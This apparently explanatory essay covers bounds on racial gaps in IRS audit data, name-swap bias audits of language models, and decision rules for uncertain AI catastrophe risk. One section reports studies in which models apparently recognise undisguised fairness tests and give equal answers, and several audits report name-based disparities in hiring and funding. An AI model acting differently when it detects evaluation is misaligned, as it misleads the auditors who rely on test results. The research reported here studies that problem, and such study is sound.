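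A small example shows why the truth might lie between them. Suppose there are two neighbourhoods of equal size. One is 80% Black and has a tax audit rate of 1.3%, while the other is 20% Black and has a rate of 0.7%. The weighted estimate of the gap is 0.36 points and the straight-line estimate is 1 point. At least two explanations fit these records:

- The IRS audits 1.5% of Black taxpayers and 0.5% of everyone else in both neighbourhoods. The true gap is 1 point, as the straight line indicates.
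- The IRS audits neighbours at the same rate whatever their race, and the neighbourhoods differ for some other reason. The true gap is 0.36 points, as the weighted estimate indicates.

If both explanations are partly right, the true gap is somewhere between 0.36 and 1. Elzayn and colleagues prove this in general. Let D be the true gap, Y whether the IRS audits someone (1 or 0), B whether that person is Black (1 or 0), and b the estimated probability that they are. With a large enough sample,

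weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

straight-line estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, Var is variance, and E is an average. The weighted estimate is therefore a lower bound and the straight-line estimate an upper bound if these conditions hold:

- Among people with the same estimated probability, Black taxpayers are on average at least as likely to face a tax audit as others.
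- Among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability are on average at least as likely to face one.
- The estimated probabilities of being Black are well calibrated.

Both conditions about tax audits are plausible. Black Americans are less likely to be married, and unmarried people may face more audits because of the rules on who can claim a child. Some research also finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and people with lower incomes face more audits in part of the income range. But if one condition holds and the other fails, both estimates can be too low or too high.

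The two estimates always have the same sign, because one is a positive multiple of the other, and the multiple depends only on how well names and addresses separate the groups. Both would have the same sign even if it were the wrong one, so the conclusion that Black taxpayers face more tax audits also depends on the conditions.

### The range without those conditions

Kallus and colleagues calculate the range of gaps that the data allow when the auditor assumes nothing about how race and outcomes are related within an area. Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 taxpayers, 40 of them Black, and the IRS audits 10 people there. Anywhere from none to all ten of those people could be Black, so the tax audit rate could be anything from 0% to 25% for Black taxpayers and from 0% to 17% for everyone else. More records of the same kind won't narrow these ranges, because they never show both race and tax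 audits for the same person.

In the example of two neighbourhoods, the gap could be up to 2 points in either direction. Elzayn and colleagues report that bounds of this kind could not establish even the direction of the real gap. A rough calculation from their published table of tax audit rates by estimated probability shows how wide the bounds would be. If every audited taxpayer had been Black, the audit rate for Black taxpayers would have been about 4.3 points higher than everyone else's. If as few as possible had been Black, it would have been about half a point lower.

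The range is narrow when names and addresses predict either race or the outcome very well, and shrinks to a single value when the prediction is perfect. This is why the weighted estimate worked for the lender who approved everyone in one neighbourhood and refused everyone in another. Kallus and colleagues argue that even a wide range is useful as a warning against drawing conclusions from poor data. But with only that warning about the IRS data, Congress and taxpayers still would not have known whether Black people faced more tax audits.

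### Testing the conditions

The conditions concern facts that can be recorded, and records existed for some people. Economists at the US Treasury matched 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina's voter register, which gave their self-reported race. The researchers could then check the calibration of the probabilities against these records, as one checks weather forecasts against the weather. The probabilities were roughly right overall but appeared too low for people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Both conditions held for taxpayers as a whole and for those who claimed the credit.

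For people who did not claim it, the data did not support the second condition, which the upper bound needs. The table compares the national ranges with the gaps that Elzayn and colleagues measured directly in North Carolina, before and after they reweighted the sample to resemble the country. All figures are in percentage points.

| | National range | North Carolina | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
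| All taxpayers | 0.81 to 1.34 | 0.84 | 1.28 |
| Claimed the credit | 1.95 to 2.89 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Did not claim it | 0.10 to 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The comparison is only approximate because North Carolina's gaps may differ from the country's. Still, both direct measurements for people who did not claim the credit are above the national range, as one would expect when the condition fails. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that they lack evidence for the upper bound in this group.

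The matched sample is also limited, because it includes only registered voters and covers less than half of the state's taxpayers. The researchers repeated the test with voter records from six other states and got similar results, although fewer people matched. They also varied how they estimated race, including a version that used only addresses and so didn't depend on names and addresses being independent. Across these versions, the lower end of the range for all taxpayers was between 0.70 and 1.02 points, and the upper end was between 1.27 and 1.74. The true gap could therefore be somewhat outside the published range, but a gap in the opposite direction looks very unlikely.

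Critics who contrast measured disparities with guesses about catastrophe would probably count this gap as a measurement. The tax audits are on record, but the researchers had to estimate the race of the people audited, so the result depends on 148 million probabilities. Readers can hold the researchers to account because they published a range, stated what would have to be true for it to contain the true figure, and tested those conditions on people whose race was known. If they had published only "2.9 times", readers could not have told how much the figure depended on the relationship between names, neighbourhoods and tax audits.

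### A race-blind system with a racial gap

The IRS doesn't use race to choose whom to audit, so Elzayn and colleagues looked for another cause. Differences among people who claimed the credit accounted for most of the gap. To find out why while avoiding the selective labels problem, they used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen people, which the IRS conducts for research.

They then simulated what would happen if the IRS knew in advance what each audit would find. The simulations kept the overall audit rate for people claiming the credit at its actual level of about 1.45%, but changed what the agency looked for when choosing whom to audit.

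| Basis for selection | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS's main program for these claimants looked for people who had claimed credits they weren't entitled to, often because of mistakes about which children they could claim. Those mistakes were more common among Black claimants. The largest underpayments came mostly from people who had hidden business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Looking for the largest underpayments would therefore have reversed the gap and recovered more unpaid tax, although each audit would have cost more.

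These simulated rates also rely on inferred race. They are harder to check than the main result because few of the randomly audited claimants appear in the North Carolina match.

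## When the audit is a test with invented applicants

Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate taxpayers' race because nobody had recorded it. Researchers who audit language models can avoid that problem by inventing the applicants. They write an application, copy it under a different name, give both versions to the model and compare its answers.

### The paired test

Economists first used this method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) takes as its template an experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. After adjusting for employer and occupation, the researchers found that the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with distinctively white names than for those with distinctively Black names.

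Gao and colleagues replaced the employers with 14 language models. They took 6,006 real job adverts and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Each model had to act as a hiring manager, considering one candidate at a time and answering "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

Only pairs with different answers affect the gap in acceptance rates. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. The gap is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points.

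This design avoids several weaknesses of audits of deployed systems. It needs no outcome label, because two applications that differ only in the name deserve the same answer whether or not the candidate would have been good at the job. Missing outcomes for people who were refused therefore don't affect the test. The researchers assign the names, so differences in qualifications can't explain a gap. Anyone with access to the model can rerun the test with the same names or new ones.

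Researchers who test a model with invented applicants have to assume that a name signals only race or gender, and that the model would treat real applicants the same way. But names also suggest social class. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked what the names in their test conveyed. The names conveyed the intended race almost perfectly, but impressions of social class varied along with race, so a gap in the model's treatment of applicants could be a response to either.

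### Conflicting results

None of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, all released in 2024 or later, significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The other four showed no clear gap.

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested 14 models on invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, and found disparities both in favor of and against non-white claimants. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored an average of 0.09 points higher than white claimants. When the models ranked several appeals together, Asian claimants came an average of 0.067 places lower than white claimants, or about one place in every 15 rankings. The rankings showed no clear difference between Black and white claimants.

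Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this reversal also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They made 40,726 requests to five models and planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, these three subjects and three kinds of answer (a rating, a yes or no, and a ranking). With a 5% threshold, about two of the 36 would look significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of comparisons. None of the differences was statistically significant after this correction.

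Other audits also found little evidence of bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations and found no statistically significant differences in 1,386 comparisons between patients after correction. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no bias in four models' responses to names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian caste.

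These results conflict less than their headlines suggest. When recent models judge applicants one at a time, most of the evidence points to a small advantage for Black names or to none. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than white names, about half of Lukk's figure and too small to pass the corrected significance threshold. Morla and colleagues found four significant results in hiring, and in all four, names typical of white men scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. They warn that their test shows only that the groups differ, not which one is the exception.

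### The models changed

Gao and colleagues gave every model the same instructions and candidates, so the design of the test can't explain why GPT-3.5-turbo differed from the rest. They suggest that companies have since trained their models to avoid favouring white applicants, and that some overcorrected. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and only one of their models dates from 2023. A model's age also can't explain all the differences. Two Llama models that Meta released four months apart in 2024 favoured Black names by 3.01 points and 0.16 points, the second of which is indistinguishable from zero.

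An average gap can also hide how often a name changes a model's answer. The Llama model with the 3.01-point gap gave different answers in 15% of pairs, but most of these differences cancelled out. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found something similar in nearly a million résumé summaries. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same whatever the name, but the evaluation of the candidate sometimes changed. When another model made hiring decisions from the summaries, the name could change the decision without any group consistently losing. An audit of group averages could miss that an applicant lost an interview because of their name.

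### The tests differed

Qwen3.5-397B appears in both Gao and colleagues' audit and Vohra and Ravikiran's, so a change of model can't explain a difference in its results. Gao and colleagues found a clear 1.04-point advantage for Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran found a slight advantage in the model's ratings, which could be due to chance, and no gap in yes-or-no hiring decisions when they pooled their five models. A likely reason for the difference is that they used only 12 hiring profiles, compared with thousands of adverts in the other audit. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only for a borderline candidate, and 12 profiles may include hardly any.

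The order of candidates can matter as much as their names. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on the same rankings was 0.049, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Roy and colleagues also found that reversing the order of two résumés could change which one a model preferred.

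In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and changed how the model learned about the user's race or gender. They sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal or salary advice. Some requests stated the user's race, while others gave only a name, used African American dialect or followed an earlier conversation. The researchers also asked the models to infer the user's race. The table shows how often two of the models identified a user as Black from each cue.

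| Cue | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% |

In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues gave racial gaps in opposite directions that were unlikely to be due to chance. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. Dialect and earlier conversations caused most of these disagreements, and names rarely did. Dialect changed OLMo 2's answers more than those of the other two models, even though OLMo 2 never identified a dialect speaker as Black. It must have been responding to the wording of the request, whether or not it associated that wording with race.

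The rest of the request also affects how much bias a test finds. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple hiring tests in which models told not to discriminate showed almost no bias. They kept that instruction but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates then reached 12%, always in favour of Black and female candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the wording of the advert can reverse the racial gap. Inclusive language favoured non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. An employer therefore learns little from a test that leaves out its own adverts and instructions.

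Some apparent disparities come from mistakes in the analysis. Morla and colleagues first measured the spread between the highest and lowest scores that a profile received under names from six groups. They divided it by the difference between two runs of an identical request, and took the result, about 2.4, as evidence of substantial bias. But six random numbers have an average range of 2.53 standard deviations, while two random numbers differ by only 1.13 on average. The ratio of those figures is 2.25, so a model that ignored names completely would have produced nearly the same result.

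Vohra and Ravikiran caught a different mistake in their own work. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than white ones. But a flaw in the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications averaged 2.96 out of 5, compared with 3.39 for the ones with white names. On comparable applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to 0.01.

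### When the model recognises a test

Lukk also asked models to divide $10,000 among four claimants. When the appeals differed only in the claimant's name, the median model gave everyone $2,500 every time. Lukk then disguised the test by giving each claimant a different story and rotating the names, so that over many requests each race appeared equally often with each story. The median model now divided the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

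Part of that rise may be noise. The $121 is the average size of gaps in either direction, so chance variation between claimants can increase it even if a model ignores race. An equal split removes this variation along with any bias.

Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. Models may recognise the test and give the socially acceptable answer. They may have learned to respond this way to similar bias tests during training, without working out the purpose of the request. Or they may be right to treat identical appeals equally. Lukk considers the behaviour specific to race and gender, because models rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of the hardship. But many people consider the cause relevant to who deserves help, so this isn't a good comparison.

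Vohra and Ravikiran made a better comparison by including some candidates who differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models ranked these candidates equally 100% of the time, as they did candidates who differed only in name, so the ties are not specific to race.

The researchers also showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what the request was for. In one version the model chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", and in the other it answered in its own words. The table shows how often the models called the request a fairness test.

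| Difference between the candidates | From the list | Own words |
|---|---|---|
| Only names from different racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Only a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Racial groups, disguised by different profiles | 70% | 2% |
| Different profiles, all names from one group | 74% | 5% |

The models gave the same answer slightly more often when there was no racial difference to detect, so the 70% doesn't show that they saw through the disguise. The list must have prompted many of these answers, much as the format of a survey question changed the public's estimates of extinction risk.

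Models seem to recognise an undisguised test. Nobody has shown that this is why they treat the applicants equally, because in these experiments the requests they recognised as tests were also the ones with identical applications. Either way, an undisguised ranking test that always ends in a tie can't show how a model would choose between real candidates, whose applications differ.

### Testing the test

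An audit may find no disparity because its method could not have detected one. To check this, researchers can plant a disparity of known size in the data and see whether their analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
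| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted values, but the ranges for the two smallest include zero. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the method reliably finds disparities of 0.25 or more but not ones as small as those in dispute. It also can't show that a model responded to the names, because the researchers planted the disparity in the rankings.

A gap can also be statistically insignificant simply because there are too few data. Equivalence bounds address this problem. Researchers choose a margin in advance, and conclude that the true gap is smaller than the margin only if the whole 90% range around their estimate lies within it. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 ranking places, from Lukk's results.

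For hiring rankings, the original data were consistent with a gap of up to 0.174 places, well outside the margin. The researchers then made 3,000 more requests, and the combined estimate was 0.008 places with a standard error of 0.027, giving a range of 0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027, or −0.036 to 0.052. This rules out a penalty as large as Lukk's, although the researchers disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result. They couldn't rule out such a penalty in lending or triage rankings, where the smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places.

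A gap within the margin may not be zero. For hiring ratings, the bound was 0.084 points, just inside the margin of 0.090, but the best estimate was a 0.047-point advantage for Black names. The margins come from an earlier study's results, so they don't show how large a gap must be to cause harm.

Young and Matthews's bounds are tight for the models' ratings of patients' pain, which differed between groups by less than one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The bounds are loose for decisions about strong opioids, where Young and Matthews couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in their first study. Differences that large would be very serious for patients. The choice of model made a much larger difference. Depending on the model and its settings, the same reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

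### How soon a result expires

Gao and colleagues published their audit in June 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model they tested that favoured white names, went out of service on 23 October, according to endoflife.date's *openai api models*. Researchers can still recalculate the 2.12-point gap from saved answers, but they can no longer try new names or adverts on the model through OpenAI's standard service. OpenAI has announced that it plans to retire GPT-4o mini, which Gao and colleagues also tested, and GPT-4o, which Lukk tested, on 14 January 2027.

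OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommends GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement for GPT-3.5-turbo. Vohra and Ravikiran tested that model and found that its hiring ratings slightly favoured Black names, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction. An employer who followed the recommendation but relied on the old audit would therefore be watching for a bias in the wrong direction. The newer audit is also becoming outdated, because OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra about a month after it appeared.

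Researchers can keep a copy of a model with published weights and test it indefinitely. Lukk included three such models for this reason, and they showed the same differences between test formats as the company-run models.

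## Deciding when no feedback will come

A government deciding whether to slow AI development can't test its decision the way an employer can order a new bias audit when the old one goes out of date, and if the most worried forecasters are right, it won't get a second try. It still has to decide, because leaving developers alone is also a choice. Many people conclude that even an unchecked estimate of the probability of catastrophe is better than none.

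The Cosmos Institute accepts that decision-makers can tolerate imprecise numbers. But it objects that defenders of this reply assume, but need to show, that someone with coherent beliefs will choose better than someone with no number. A wrong number can be worse than a sensible default, and how much harm it does depends on how the decision-maker uses it.

### Expected value

The usual method is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a town can pay $2 million for a barrier that would prevent a flood with a 10% chance of causing $50 million in damage. The barrier saves $5 million in expectation, so the town should buy it.

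A town that makes many such decisions will come out ahead on average if its probabilities are roughly right. That argument is weaker for a single decision about extinction, because good and bad luck can't even out. Other defences of the method don't depend on repetition. Some theorems show that anyone whose preferences obey certain consistency rules acts as if maximising an expected value. Bradley, a philosopher who doubts that a single probability is always the best model of uncertainty, disputes such arguments. Even if the arguments succeed, they show only that a person should have some probability, not which one.

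The forum post *How to think about an uncertain future* argues that expected value works well for comparing global health charities backed by good evidence, but is often the wrong tool when estimates are highly uncertain.

### Pascal's wager

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is rational, however unlikely it is that God exists, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in some arguments about AI. If extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might ever be born, the loss would be so large that even a minute probability of extinction makes preventing it everybody's top priority.

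Suppose the future could contain 10 quadrillion lives. A project that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a trillion then saves 10,000 lives in expectation, more than a vaccination programme that is certain to save 5,000. If the true reduction is one in a quadrillion, the project saves only ten. No test can distinguish those two probabilities, yet the choice between the project and the programme depends on which is right. An opponent could also claim that the project delays a technology that would have prevented extinction from another cause, and that this delay raises the probability of extinction by two in a trillion. The project would then lose more lives than it saves in expectation.

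According to the Cosmos Institute, communities that worry about AI call this problem "Pascal's mugging". The charity evaluator GiveWell has warned against taking such estimates at face value. One way to follow that advice is to average a new estimate with what is known about similar projects, giving less weight to whichever is less reliable. Suppose similar projects typically do one unit of good per dollar, give or take one, and somebody claims 1,000 units for a new project. If the claim's likely error is 1,000 units, the weighted average is about 1.001, and if it is only 10, the average is about 11. A very large estimate therefore counts for little until someone reduces its likely error. But the method needs a set of similar projects, and people who disagree about the right reference class for AI will also disagree about which projects are similar.

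Much of the argument for acting on AI risk isn't a Pascal's wager, however, because a 3% or 10% chance of disaster is not minute. People routinely pay to protect themselves against less likely disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this when they consider the loss of billions of lives instead of infinite stakes. They say even a 1% risk would then justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, so they want to know what the 1% is based on.

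### Where checking would change the decision

A decision-maker doesn't always need to know the probability accurately. Suppose a measure costs C and cuts the risk of a catastrophe by a fraction f, and the catastrophe would cause a loss L. If the catastrophe has probability p, the measure averts pfL in expectation. It therefore pays for itself if

p > C/(fL).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that L is $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year, and f is 1%. The table compares three hypothetical costs with the 2022 tournament's median forecasts of extinction through AI, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among specialists.

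| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.38%? | Worth it at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| $10 billion | 1% | No | Yes |
| $50 billion | 5% | No | No |

The two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight, but the difference matters only for the $10 billion measure. If a government thought the two medians equally likely to be right, it would use their average, 1.69%, and buy the measure for an expected gain of $6.9 billion. If it could first check which was right, it would buy only if the 3% median was right, and its expected gain would rise to $10 billion, so the check is worth $3.1 billion. For the other two measures the check is worth nothing, because neither answer would change the decision.

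A limited budget complicates this. Suppose the government could instead spend the $100 million on something that brings $5 billion in benefits. The AI measure averts an expected $3.8 billion in losses at the 0.38% median and $30 billion at the 3% median, so even the cheap measure is now worth choosing only at the higher one. The Cosmos Institute notes that Open Philanthropy used subjective probabilities to weigh AI risk against global health, biosecurity and the welfare of farm animals. A funder making such comparisons needs much better numbers than one asking only whether a measure is worth its cost.

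The calculation also depends on f, which is just as hard to check as p. If the measure cuts the risk by 0.1% instead of 1%, every break-even probability is ten times higher, and the $10 billion measure isn't worth buying at either median. If the measure makes catastrophe more likely, f is negative and the measure isn't justified at any value of p. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to have that effect, so agreement on p wouldn't settle their dispute with supporters of restrictions.

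In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, thinks concentrating on p is a mistake. Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers and governments can change the risk by what they do. That makes f more useful than p, but p is still needed because halving a negligible risk achieves very little.

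The same calculation limits what an action reveals about someone's beliefs. Karger is right that decision-makers rely on implicit forecasts, but a minister who accepts the $100 million measure and refuses the $10 billion one has shown only that they act as if p were between 0.01% and 1%. The minister didn't need a more precise figure to make these decisions and may never have had one in mind.

### Risk and uncertainty

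In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where a person can calculate the odds, from uncertainty, where the situation is too poorly understood for that. By Knight's distinction, a roulette wheel involves risk but AI catastrophe involves uncertainty, and a decision-maker shouldn't make up a probability for it just because a calculation needs one.

The standard objection is that people can turn any uncertainty into a risk by assigning it a subjective probability. The Cosmos Institute again answers that such a probability isn't trustworthy without feedback.

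Knight's distinction leaves open what to do instead. The Cosmos Institute answers by describing how institutions already behave. Governments fund preparations for pandemics without agreeing on how likely the next one is. Institutions back several approaches at once, start with cheap steps they can reverse, and ask for visible progress before committing more money. They also set thresholds for observable harms and keep the ability to change course.

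These habits are sensible, and some of them need very little forecasting. But reacting to observable harm works only if smaller harms come before the catastrophe and leave time to respond, and the people most worried about AI doubt that they will. A government that funds several approaches also has to decide how much each gets, which still requires a rough judgment of how likely each danger is.

### Sets of probabilities

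Imprecise probability represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities, so someone who can't settle on one can keep several. The chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a way to picture the set as a group of avatars, each with its own precise opinion. Every avatar assigns a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, but for a coin of unknown bias their answers might range from 10% to 90%.

Choosing is harder when the avatars disagree. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several decision rules and shows with a small numerical example that they give different answers. The $10 billion measure can also illustrate this. The table shows the expected loss in billions of dollars, including the cost of the measure, when the set of probabilities runs from 0.38% to 3%.

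| | If p is 0.38% | If p is 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 380 | 3,000 |
| Buy the measure | 386 | 2,980 |

- *Worst case (Γ-maximin).* Judge each option by its worst expected result across the set, and pick the best of these. The worst results are 3,000 and 2,980, so the government buys the measure.
- *Best case (Γ-maximax).* Judge each option by its best expected result. These are 380 and 386, so the government does nothing.
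- *Maximality.* Prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the set. A forum question, *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, presents this as a natural extension of expected value. Here neither option is preferred, and the government may do either.

People who call for caution usually have the worst-case rule in mind. In this example it means acting on the highest forecast in the set, so the choice of which forecasts to include largely determines the decision. If the set includes Yudkowsky's 95%, almost any measure is worth paying for under the rule, while a sceptic who includes only forecasts below 1% will use the same rule to reject the $10 billion measure.

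The worst-case rule can also pick an option that is never the best one. Suppose a claim has a probability somewhere between 20% and 80%. One ticket pays £1 if the claim is true, another pays £1 if it is false, and a third pays 40 pence either way. Whatever the probability, one of the first two tickets is worth at least 50 pence in expectation. But either could be worth as little as 20 pence, so the rule picks the third, which is always worth 40.

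Maximality avoids such excessive caution but rules out too few choices. Suppose a claim has a probability between 10% and 90%. One bet wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false, and a second bet has the opposite payoffs. Someone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But each bet on its own has a negative expected value for some probabilities in that range, so maximality permits a person to refuse the first and then the second. Defenders can answer that the person should plan for both bets together, but this requires knowing that the second is coming.

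New evidence can also cause problems by making probabilities less precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, the usual way to learn something is to update every probability in the set. Suppose a friend who knows whether the 10%-to-90% claim is true tosses a fair coin and reveals only that it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it isn't. Heads must now be exactly as probable as the claim, so its probability widens from 50% to a range of 10% to 90%. Philosophers call this dilation, and critics find it absurd that learning something true should make a person less sure about a fair coin. Bradley defends sets of probabilities against this objection. The Encyclopedia adds that the lowest and highest values leave out part of what a person believes, including, here, the connection between the coin and the claim.

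### Policies that hold up across many futures

In Bradley's example, engineers have to build flood defences before anyone knows how future floods will be distributed. For such cases, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) propose robust satisficing in *What Makes A Good Decision*. People should decide what result would be good enough, then choose the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances, rather than the one with the highest expected value. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, have developed tools for analysing long-term policies in a similar way.

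Suppose a town is choosing between three walls, and a flood that comes over the top does $20 million of damage. The table gives the total cost of wall and damage in millions of dollars. The town considers a wall good enough for a given flood if its total cost is within $4 million of the lowest for that flood.

| Highest flood | 2-metre wall | 4-metre wall | 5-metre wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 metres | 1 | 3 | 8 |
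| 3 metres | 21 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 metres | 21 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 metres | 21 | 23 | 8 |
| Good enough in | 1 future | 3 futures | 1 future |

Robust satisficing favours the 4-metre wall, and the town never had to say how likely each flood was. But Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough*, ask whether robust satisficing is plausible only because people are implicitly relying on probabilities. For example, if the town's planners divide the 5-metre flood into four futures, one for each season, the 5-metre wall is good enough in four futures and the 4-metre wall in three. The rule now favours the 5-metre wall, even though the river hasn't changed. The planners can reject this way of counting by saying that the four new futures are less likely than the others, but that is a judgment of probability.

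Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why a robust option should only have to be good enough, when a decision-maker could look for the best option and still take robustness into account. The choice of wall depends as much on the $4 million limit as on the list of floods. With a limit of $7 million, the highest wall is good enough in every future and wins outright.

Even so, the exercise is useful in practice without any counting, because it shows the futures in which each option would fail. The town learns that its choice between the two higher walls depends on whether a flood above 4 metres is a serious possibility, so it should spend its research budget on that question.

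### Precaution

The 1992 Rio Declaration, a statement of environmental principles adopted at a United Nations conference, contains a well-known version of the precautionary principle. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Applied to AI, the principle would defeat the argument that governments must wait because nobody can verify a probability of extinction. But the principle doesn't specify which measures to take, and someone still has to judge roughly how much harm a measure would prevent before calling it cost-effective.

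A stronger version requires anyone who wants to do something new to show first that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that this rules out every option, because inaction has dangers of its own. A government that stops AI development may also prevent treatments that would have saved lives, and it can't prove that stopping is safe. Supporters can answer that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent, so the two dangers shouldn't be weighted equally. That is a good reason to give up more to avoid extinction, but it doesn't establish how much more, or how long a delay would be justified for a danger that most superforecasters put below 1%.

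### Helpful even if the risk is negligible

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that are worthwhile even if the risk is negligible, and to make policymaking more responsive to new evidence. A reader replied in a comment that governments should also make sure their policies help if the risk is high.

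Three invented programmes show what is at stake in this exchange. Repairing widely used software costs $1 billion, brings $2 billion in ordinary benefits and cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.1%. Better security at AI companies also costs $1 billion, brings $1.2 billion in ordinary benefits and cuts the risk by 5%. Research on controlling advanced AI costs $100 million, cuts the risk by 1% and has no other use. With a loss of $100 trillion, as before, these are the expected net benefits in billions of dollars:

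| | Risk is zero | Risk is 0.38% | Risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | +1.0 | +1.4 | +4 |
| Security at AI companies | +0.2 | +19.2 | +150 |
| Control research | −0.1 | +3.7 | +30 |

The first two programmes pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, and a government could adopt both without believing any forecast. This is an advantage because people who will never agree about extinction could agree on these programmes. But a government that can afford only one of them needs a view about the risk. The repairs are slightly better if the risk is zero, but security is far better if either tournament median is right.

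The research fails the test, although the superforecasters' median would justify it nearly forty times over. If every policy must pay for itself even when the risk is negligible, a policy can be rejected on the lowest estimate alone, just as it can be rejected on the highest alone under the worst-case rule. The reader's condition fixes the ranking but can't replace the test, since a halt to all AI development might look excellent if the risk is high and ruinous if it isn't. A government could apply the test strictly to expensive or coercive policies and accept small losses on cheap ones. The research would then go ahead, at a cost of $100 million if the fear proves groundless.

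### Accuracy and legitimacy

Suppose a forecaster with a flawless record on events like AI catastrophe gave a probability of 5% but couldn't explain it. The figure would probably be accurate, but by Narayanan and Kapoor's standard of public justification, a government still couldn't use it to restrict people's freedom. Conversely, a law based on a weak forecast would be legitimate if a parliament had debated the forecast in public and heard from everyone affected, even if the law later proved to be a mistake.

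Better forecasting alone therefore can't make a policy legitimate. How much justification officials owe depends on the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor say that for lower-stakes policies, such as preparing for economic disruption, it matters less whether every reasonable person accepts the forecast.

The break-even calculation makes some measures easier to justify. A minister who wants to spend $100 million only has to argue that the risk is above 1 in 10,000 and that the measure would reduce it by the stated amount, and to publish both assumptions. The minister doesn't have to defend an estimate of 3% or 0.38%. A ban on open releases of AI models is much harder to justify, because its costs are larger and less evenly shared.

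### How large a gap is too large

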